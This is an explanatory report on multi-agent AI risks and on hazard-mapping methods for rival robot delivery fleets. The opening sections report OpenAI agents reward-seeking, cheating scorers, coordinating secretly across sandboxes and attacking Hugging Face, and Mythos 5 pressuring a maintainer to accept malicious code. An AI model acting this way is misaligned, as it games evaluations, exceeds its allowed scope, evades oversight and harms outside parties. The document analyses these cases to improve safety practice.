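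The test conditions also limit what can be concluded about products from the incident. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it added the instructions and surrounding software that its coding product uses, and the models compromised systems outside their task less than 1% as often as before. The reduction is large, but OpenAI measured it itself, and developers will continue to test models with reduced safeguards.

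### Four explanations

OpenAI trains its models to split a job among several agents that communicate through an official tool, and believes this taught them to collaborate in general, including through unapproved channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication didn't become more common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training to take orders from a coordinating agent could also explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers. Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission. He would be less worried if this kind of training were the main cause than if agents were learning to coordinate as a general strategy because it helps them succeed.

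A second explanation is that the agents had a habit of helping peers. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some spent their last resources passing on what they knew. In the experiments on welfare regard, models also sometimes gave up resources for each other. But developers deliberately train models to help whoever is asking, and a request on the board may have looked to an agent much like one from a user.

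Agents may also have identified with the group. They called it a "collective", and one reasoned that it should obey the group. Such language is weak evidence, because agents that read thousands of messages in a certain style are likely to adopt that style. The agent that called off its own experiment to protect its score didn't put the group first.

The remaining explanation is reward-seeking, a drive to get a passing score by any available means. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating during training. For example, an agent asked to recreate a hidden program copied it instead and received full credit. The pattern of participation also fits this explanation. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.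 Agents were also more likely to participate the longer they worked.

Reward-seeking best explains why agents went looking and why nearly all of them wanted information about the scorer. It doesn't explain why an agent would arrange to send information to others after its own run had ended. It seems most likely that reward-seeking led agents to the board and training to collaborate shaped what they did there.

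Anderson cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have given its members an excuse more than it changed them. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could repeat the test in a properly closed environment. It could give some agents solvable tasks, use versions of the model with and without training to collaborate, and let some agents find a board that offers no help with cheating. If agents with solvable tasks still took risks for strangers, reward-seeking could not fully explain their behavior.

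### Coordination across test runs

A second case involves Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anderson relays a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test. Instances of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that of OpenAI's agents, but because it involves a second developer, such behaviour is harder to attribute to one company's methods.

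Coordination between test runs also distorts the results. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a way into a system, and an evaluator runs it 20 times in a row. If the runs are independent, the evaluator should expect two successes. But if the first successful agent leaves instructions that every later one finds and uses, the expected number is about 12. The evaluator might then conclude that an agent working alone succeeds 60% of the time.

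### When people give the orders

Agents can also act together because people tell them to. A hacking group called GTG-1002 planned an espionage operation and used coordinated Claude agents to carry it out. Anderson draws on this case to warn about harmful tasks being split into harmless-looking pieces.

On Moltbook, a social network for agents, the human contribution is harder to see. An owner can tell an agent what to post, give it a personality that makes certain posts likely, or leave it to respond to others. All three can produce the same post. If a hundred agents write about forming a union, they may have influenced each other, or a few owners may have prompted the posts as a joke. Researchers can describe what appears on the site by counting posts and replies, but they need some record of what owners told their agents to determine how much of it the agents originated.

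OpenAI's agents are more informative in this respect because investigators could read their instructions and much of their reasoning. Nobody had told the agents to look for each other or to attack Hugging Face.

### Why cases can't give rates

One well-documented case is enough to refute a general claim. Since July, developers can no longer credibly argue that agents in separate sandboxes can't coordinate, or that agents won't take on a harmful project unless someone assigns it to them. A case can also reveal a sequence of events that nobody would have thought to test, such as a shared misunderstanding about a scorer leading to an attack on an outside company. Hammond and colleagues had warned of groups that develop dangerous goals or abilities, but their catalogue couldn't include that kind of detail.

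OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 1,200 used the board, so at most about 6% took part. That share is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an agent will join such a group, because the agents didn't decide independently. Most joined because others were already there, and hundreds switched to the attack within hours of a single discovery. For estimating how often such groups form, the 1,200 agents are therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200. The figure of over 90% for joining the attack also reflects decisions that weren't independent, and it applies only to agents that were already on the board.

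The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, and a maintainer received malicious code. If agents in another test quietly exchanged answers and harmed nobody outside it, there may be no report of it. Like the catalogues, the public cases also leave out tests in which nothing happened.

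## Methods for mapping ethical hazards before deployment

Alder and Rowan need to find out what their fleets might do together before an accident happens. Before launch, they can draw up a hazard map, which records how each hazard arises, whom it could harm, how likely and severe the harm is, and who must act. Of the several methods that help fill in the map, some are better at finding parts that break, and others at finding parts that work but interfere with each other.

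### Ethical risk assessment

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, extends ordinary safety practice. As Winfield and Winkle describe the process, assessors identify hazards, judge how acceptable the risks are, and decide how to reduce them. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023*, covers a robot's whole lifecycle and addresses managers and operators as well as designers.

Winfield and Winkle's imaginary teddy bear, RoboTed, illustrates the range of possible remedies. Some add a function, such as making the bear "need to sleep" to limit obsessive play. Others change a function, such as having the bear use the parents' voice whenever they are listening through it. Winfield and Winkle also recommended removing the bear's child-minding function altogether, because they thought parents were very likely to rely on it too much, with serious consequences. *Ethical Risk Assessment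 for Social Robots* (2022) applies the same method to a real toy called Purrble.

Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to swarms in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*. They consider hazards both for the individual robot and for the whole group, since thirty robots can block a hospital entrance where one would only be a nuisance. In one of their examples, which resembles Alder and Rowan, neighbourhoods own courier robots that carry parcels, pastries and items that neighbours swap. The table shows six of the ten risks they list.

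| Risk | Likelihood | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Local people don't trust the swarm | High | They help to design, own and control it |
| Poorer areas get no robots | High | Public money for robots in every community |
| Robots collect sensitive information | Medium | Process data on the robot and delete it regularly |
| Delivery staff lose work | Medium | Use robots for unmet needs, and let customers ask for a person |
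| Nobody knows who runs a robot | Medium | Put the owner's name and contact details on it |
| Robots bring goods that the recipient didn't agree to | Low | Get consent before the robot sets off |

The levels rate only likelihood, so they don't show which risks would do the most harm. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial robot swarm when they wrote, so the levels aren't based on operating records. Two of the remedies also conflict. Local ownership is meant to build trust, but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that supplying every community may require a centralised service. Because their example has no rival swarm, it doesn't cover price-fixing or disputes between owners.

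### Hazards without a broken part

Failure mode and effects analysis is an older method in which engineers go through a system part by part, asking how each could fail, what would happen and how anyone would notice. This works well for wheels and radios, but the two fleets can cause harm even when every part works.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for such cases. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that many modern safety problems come from unsafe interactions between components that function correctly. Applied to the narrow lane that both fleets use, STPA has four steps:

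1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is that robots fill the lane and force people into the road.
2. Draw who controls what, including the orders each controller gives and the feedback it receives. Each dispatcher controls forty robots, but nobody controls the lane.
3. For each order, ask when it would be unsafe.
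4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe order, and set a constraint that prevents it.

For the third step, *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways an order can be unsafe. The examples below concern an order to use the lane in one direction only.

| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| A dispatcher doesn't give it | Robots keep entering from both ends |
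| A dispatcher gives it when it shouldn't | The lane is already full of people leaving a school |
| The timing or sequence is wrong | Alder switches at noon and Rowan three minutes later |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Alder returns to two-way traffic while Rowan's robots are still in the lane |

Suppose the lane is empty and each dispatcher sends in ten robots, one group from each end. Both maps are correct and every robot follows its orders, so an engineer who checked only for faulty parts would find nothing to fix. The drawing from the second step shows the problem, which is that two controllers use the same lane and neither gets feedback about the other's orders. A suitable constraint is to allow only one firm's robots in the lane at a time. Neither firm can impose this on the other, so the two firms have to agree to it.

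*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors of timing and duration could be especially hard to correct when AI acts faster than its human controllers. If the robots can fill the lane in one minute, a controller who checks her alerts every five minutes can't stop them in time.

STPA identifies only the causes of losses that somebody listed at the start. If Alder's engineers list injuries but not high prices, they won't find the risk of a cartel.

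### Limits for a whole swarm

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for showing that a swarm is safe even though nobody programs its joint behaviour directly. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom. The process has six stages:

1. Describe the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements.
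3. Decide what data the robots may use and how to test them.
4. Design the rules that each robot follows.
5. Verify that the resulting behaviour meets the requirements.
6. Put the swarm into its real setting, test it again, and record where conditions differ from the earlier tests.

Many of the requirements apply to the swarm as a whole. Fewer than 10% of the robots may be standing still outside the delivery site at any time. Together, the robots may come within two metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds, or fewer than twenty if some are faulty. They may share data only within five metres of each other.

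Another requirement is that a trained person monitors between 5 and 20 robots at a time. By that standard, Alder needs at least two controllers for its forty robots, but it has only one. The firm could discover this shortfall from its plans, before deploying any robots.

A safety expert reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked all but one of them in a simulation. But the simulated space measured four metres by four, while the cloakroom is meant to serve events with up to 10,000 people. The researchers did not take an example through the whole process, and they left ethical requirements to later work. A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), combines several ways of verifying a swarm's behaviour. This is sensible because a simulation and a mathematical model may miss different problems.

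### Asking the people affected

A limit on how often robots come within two metres of a person is the same for all pedestrians, and an engineer might not realise that robots near the shopfronts are a bigger problem for blind people. Anticipatory ethics, which examines a technology's possible effects while people can still change it, is one way to identify such problems.

TechEthos, a European project, wrote scenarios about new technologies, discussed them in workshops and developed a game to identify further ethical issues. The project covered climate engineering, neurotechnology and extended reality, so its results don't transfer directly to robots, but Alder and Rowan could use the same method. They could describe an ordinary Tuesday two years after launch, when most shops take orders only through agents, and ask a blind pedestrian, a pharmacist, a courier and a customer without a smartphone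 what that day would be like for them.

People may also ask for different evidence than engineers would offer. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), community members consulted about wellbeing robots wanted to know how they could tell that a robot was safe. They called for extensive tests with a diverse range of people.

Consultation has limited use if the firms have already bought the robots and can change only details. Winfield and colleagues therefore want a group of stakeholders to review the concept, and be able to reject it, before anyone designs the system. After launch, a governance board that includes these stakeholders and independent experts could order changes. It would supervise the swarm closely during a probationary period and again after any serious accident.

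If two rival firms each set up their own board, neither board can do anything about the other firm's fleet. The town could solve this by making a joint board a condition of letting the robots use its pavements.

### Testing in stages

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm. They would combine simulations with records of real operation, comparisons with a baseline, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Each test should measure what it claims to measure, give consistent results and match what happens in practice. For the two fleets, the stages might look like this:

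| Stage | What the firms run | What would stop the test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Both dispatchers, using last month's orders | They exchange prices or agree on districts |
| Closed yard | Ten robots from each firm, with volunteers who include a wheelchair user | Robots trap someone or force her off the path |
| Limited release | Both fleets on four streets, with staff nearby | A dispatcher stores the other fleet's positions |
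| Full release | The whole town, with a shared emergency stop | Any serious injury, or a breach of an agreed limit |

A problem can be absent from a trial and still occur every day in full operation. If it doesn't occur in *n* independent deliveries, the firms can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 deliveries without the problem, the rate could still be 1%, or eight times a day if the two fleets make 800 deliveries a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 deliveries without the problem, or 38 days of full operation.

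Even this assumes the deliveries are independent. One error in a shared map can affect every delivery on a given day, so for that hazard the firms should count days rather than deliveries, and 38 days is a small sample.

### A hazard map for the two fleets

The map below covers eight kinds of shared state. The scores are illustrative and apply to each hazard with no remedy in place. Severity runs from 1 (a brief annoyance) through 3 (losing money or a useful service) to 5 (death or lasting injury). Likelihood runs from 1 (less than once in ten years) through 3 (about once a year) to 5 (every week).

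| Shared state | Mechanism | Who bears the harm | Severity | Likelihood, and evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots' positions | Privacy: stored trails from both fleets reveal who gets medicine and when she is out | Customers and their households | 4 | 3. The inference is easy, but nobody has counted real cases |
| Planned routes | Divided districts: each dispatcher keeps to half the town and raises its prices | Customers and small shops | 3 | 3. Simulated sellers colluded quickly, but nobody has tested couriers |
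| Blocked pavements | Shared map error: one wrong entry sends both fleets into the same lane | Patients and pedestrians | 4 | 4. Simulated swarms use rules that could spread errors, but there are no street data |
| Each robot's next few metres | Exploitation: people learn that robots always yield, and step in front of them | Customers who wait longer | 2 | 5. People exploited AI players in games, less so in Japan, but there has been no street trial |
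| Joint plans and messages | Responsibility gap: a joint diversion injures someone, and each firm blames the other | The injured person | 5 | 2. There are precedents in human organisations, but none for rival fleets |
| Battery levels and faults | Overload: a controller misses a robot that has stalled on a dropped kerb | Wheelchair users | 3 | 4. Researchers warn of overload among swarm operators |
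| Arrival times | False confidence: a patient relies on a wrong estimate and doesn't get medicine elsewhere | Patients | 4 | 2. This is a guess until the firms check old estimates |
| Access instructions | Leak: a dispatcher passes on a customer's disability to save time at her door | Disabled customers | 4 | 3. Agents in an experiment used each other's stored results unprompted |

The second half of the map turns these descriptions into things to do.

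| Hazard | How someone would notice | Remedy | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | An auditor tries to identify patients from the stored data | Delete positions after ten seconds | Both firms, with checks by the data-protection regulator |
| Divided districts | Fewer addresses get offers from both firms, and prices rise | Allow only fixed messages about obstructions and crossings | Both firms and the competition authority |
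| Shared map error | Both fleets abandon a street that is open | Let entries expire, and require a second sighting before both fleets divert | Both firms, under their agreement |
| Exploitation | Staff compare how long a robot and a human courier wait at the same spot | Avoid narrow spots at busy times, without storing images of people | Each firm |
| Responsibility gap | In a rehearsed accident, neither firm accepts the claim | Agree on joint liability and insurance before launch | The town, as a condition of its permission |
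| Overload | Staff stall a robot on purpose and time the response | Give each controller at most 20 robots, and show urgent faults first | Each firm |
| False confidence | Each firm compares its estimates with actual arrivals | Show a range, and phone patients about delays | The firm that took the order |
| Leak | A volunteer's invented instruction turns up at the other firm | Share only the extra minutes needed, not the reason | The firm that took the order |

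Some assessors multiply severity by likelihood. That would give exploitation and the responsibility gap the same score of 10, although exploitation makes groceries late and the responsibility gap could leave an injured person without compensation. Keeping severity and likelihood separate preserves this difference.

Fixing one hazard can also make another worse. To determine who caused an accident, investigators need a log of what the dispatchers told each other, but a detailed log would recreate the trails the firms had promised to delete. The firms could keep the messages for 30 days without customers' addresses, and let only accident investigators read them.

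The last column matters most when a firm can't solve the problem by itself. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to recognise the limits of their own influence. Alder can delete Rowan's positions from its own computers, but it can't check whether Rowan has deleted Alder's. An entry that lists only "the operators" would hide this limit.

### Weighing a benefit against a hazard

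Like the catalogues of failures, a map of hazards alone leaves out the benefits. Winfield and colleagues raise this concern about their own process, and want stakeholders to check that the promised benefits survive the design and testing. Comparing several versions of the same exchange makes the benefits visible. Suppose the trials gave these results for sharing positions (the figures are invented):

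| | No sharing | Positions deleted after ten seconds | Positions kept for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked pavements per year | 1,400 | 300 | 290 |
| Customers whose medical deliveries the pooled data would reveal | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Sharing positions briefly prevents 1,100 blockages a year. Storing them prevents only ten more and exposes 300 customers' medical deliveries. To choose storage, the firms would have to believe that preventing one blocked pavement justifies exposing 30 people's medical deliveries. They can reject that option without estimating the monetary value of privacy.

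The choice between no sharing and brief sharing is less one-sided than it looks in the table, because someone could secretly record the messages. Customers also bear the privacy risk, while pedestrians get the benefit of clearer pavements. If the remaining risk is more than trivial, the firms should give customers a say in the decision or offer them a collection point instead of delivery to the door.

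### How well the methods find hazards

There is little evidence on how many hazards these methods miss. *GPT versus Humans* (Rousi, Mäkitalo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. Eleven researchers with doctorates took part in one or both of two workshops on robots that cooperate in a home. The scenario had two vacuum cleaners of the same brand and a robot arm from another company. Then two teams of three GPT-3.5 agents discussed the ethics of similar systems, and a seventh agent judged their answers.

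| | Human experts | GPT-3.5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 21 themes across two workshops | 103 ideas, including proposed solutions |
| Main emphasis | Communication, cooperation and corporate misconduct | Privacy, bias, accountability and transparency |
| Example of a concern | Robots might withhold information from rival brands, falsify it or block their way | People might come to depend too much on the technology |

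The experts' concerns were more specific to robots from different companies, while the agents mostly repeated themes from existing guidelines. However, the experts didn't mention dependence on technology. One of their concerns seems to have anticipated Claude's later bias towards agents labelled as Claude.

The comparison wasn't fair to the agents, though. The experts had a concrete household to think about, but the agents' project description was only "build a team of large language model agents cooperating". That alone might explain why their answers were so general. The length of the discussion may also have mattered, since one team raised 6 kinds of problem in 5 rounds and the other raised 19 in 15. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the human experts were the researchers themselves. Rousi and colleagues also didn't test which concerns later proved important. A firm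 could reasonably use both people and a current model, as long as it gives them the same detailed scenario.

Other evaluations have similar weaknesses. Menon and colleagues asked whether their workshop method, EHAZOP, was useful and easy to apply, but the only participants were its five authors. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues assessed a real robot for a hospital's radiology department. They combined BS 8611 with an "ethics canvas", a worksheet that prompts a team to consider a technology's effects. The canvas was productive, yielding 49 items, but that number doesn't indicate how many hazards the team missed.

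A better test would give the same design to several teams, each using a different method, and seal their maps until the system had run for a year. An independent group could then count how many actual harms each team had foreseen. It should also count how many predicted harms never happened, because otherwise a team could win by listing every harm it could think of.

### The 2026 incidents in hindsight

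The incidents of 2026 offer a rougher test. Besides Hammond and colleagues' catalogue, Anderson cites *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which had warned of rogue swarms and of several agents manipulating people together. The table compares such warnings with incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Mythos 5 agents pressured a software maintainer.

| Feature | Had anyone named it? | Why that didn't prevent it |
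|---|---|---|
| A group acts in ways that nobody assigned | Yes | Developers mostly tested agents one at a time |
| Agents pressure a real person | Yes, in general terms | The test could still reach real people |
| Many agents make the same mistake | Yes, as a result of using similar models | Agents that submitted an answer couldn't report back |
| Isolated agents turn a software service into a message board | Not in the warnings that Anderson cites | Staff had seen the messages but let the test continue |
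| Agents attack a company to learn about a scorer | Not in the warnings that Anderson cites | Nobody corrected their false belief about the scoring |

The literature covered the general dangers but mostly not the specific routes. More detailed catalogues would have helped only a little, because the main problem was that developers could know about a danger without having to act on it. Anderson notes that developers' safety reports on their models contained almost no tests of several agents together. He found only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring during the tests that led to the attack.

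A hazard map for OpenAI's test would have needed an entry for files that more than one sandbox could read and write. The warning sign would be text that one agent wrote and another read. The remedy would be to give each sandbox its own copy of the service, and a named person would have to stop the test at the first such message. This might have worked without anyone predicting an attack on Hugging Face, because agents were already leaving each other notes in May.

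*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI. It adds the useful rule that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. OpenAI's test ran with reduced safeguards, so it would have needed much stronger barriers around it to compensate.

But the right entry is easy to write after reading about the incident. An assessor who saw only the original test plan might have spent her time on other services, or the staff might have overruled the person who wanted to stop. Researchers could check the first possibility by giving the plan to engineers who haven't heard of the incident and asking them to find every channel between the sandboxes.

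### Behaviour that nobody can list in advance

Some people object that mapping hazards is futile for systems whose behaviour emerges from interactions. Abeywickrama and colleagues partly agree. They think the usual engineering sequence of requirements, design and then tests before deployment is unlikely to suit such systems.

The firms can limit the harm without listing every behaviour, which nobody can do. A rule that fewer than 10% of robots may stand still works whether they stop because of a software fault, a convention or a street party. Similarly, the firms can list all the channels between the dispatchers without predicting how the dispatchers will use them.

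STPA also works for some systems that change while they run. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended the method to such systems and applied it to three examples from earlier research. Their conclusion that the method is applicable is modest, since they analysed published designs and didn't follow the systems in use. A language-model dispatcher can change its behaviour in many more ways than a system that switches between known settings.

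The objection is strongest for harms that nobody measures. The convention of keeping to the shopfronts could satisfy every limit on collisions and stationary robots while making the pavement unusable for blind pedestrians. The firms would learn about this only if someone complained and the firms had to listen. That is a good reason to have a governance board and to update the map after every complaint and near miss. It is also a reason to be able to stop both fleets at once, because the first sign of an unlisted hazard may be serious harm.

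### When a checklist replaces judgement

People may also complete the map and stop thinking about the hazards. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes how this can happen with drone swarms in disaster response. An organisation turns a principle such as "meaningful human control" into logs and authorisations, which reach the operator as prompts on a screen. She remains formally responsible but may have no real chance to object. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame her because she was closest to the system.

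Suppose Alder responds to the risk of map errors by requiring its controller to approve every diversion. If there are 150 diversions in an eight-hour shift, she gets a request every 3.2 minutes on average while also watching forty robots. She will probably start approving them without looking. Alder could then show an investigator a complete record of human approval, even though she had not stopped any bad diversions.

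Longo suggests judging such procedures by whether they support human judgement or merely demonstrate control on paper. Alder could test this by occasionally inserting an obviously wrong diversion. If the controller approves it, the firm should give her fewer diversions to review and more time for each, rather than discipline her for carelessness. She should also be able to stop the fleet without first proving that something is wrong.

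Abandoning checklists wouldn't solve the problem, because people who rely only on their own judgement forget things too. Rousi and colleagues' experts were highly qualified and still missed a concern that GPT-3.5 raised. Reid and colleagues call their methods "a toolkit, not a prescription", and Winfield and Winkle used theirs the same way. No score in their assessment required them to remove RoboTed's child-minding function, but they decided that a warning or a change of voice wouldn't be enough.
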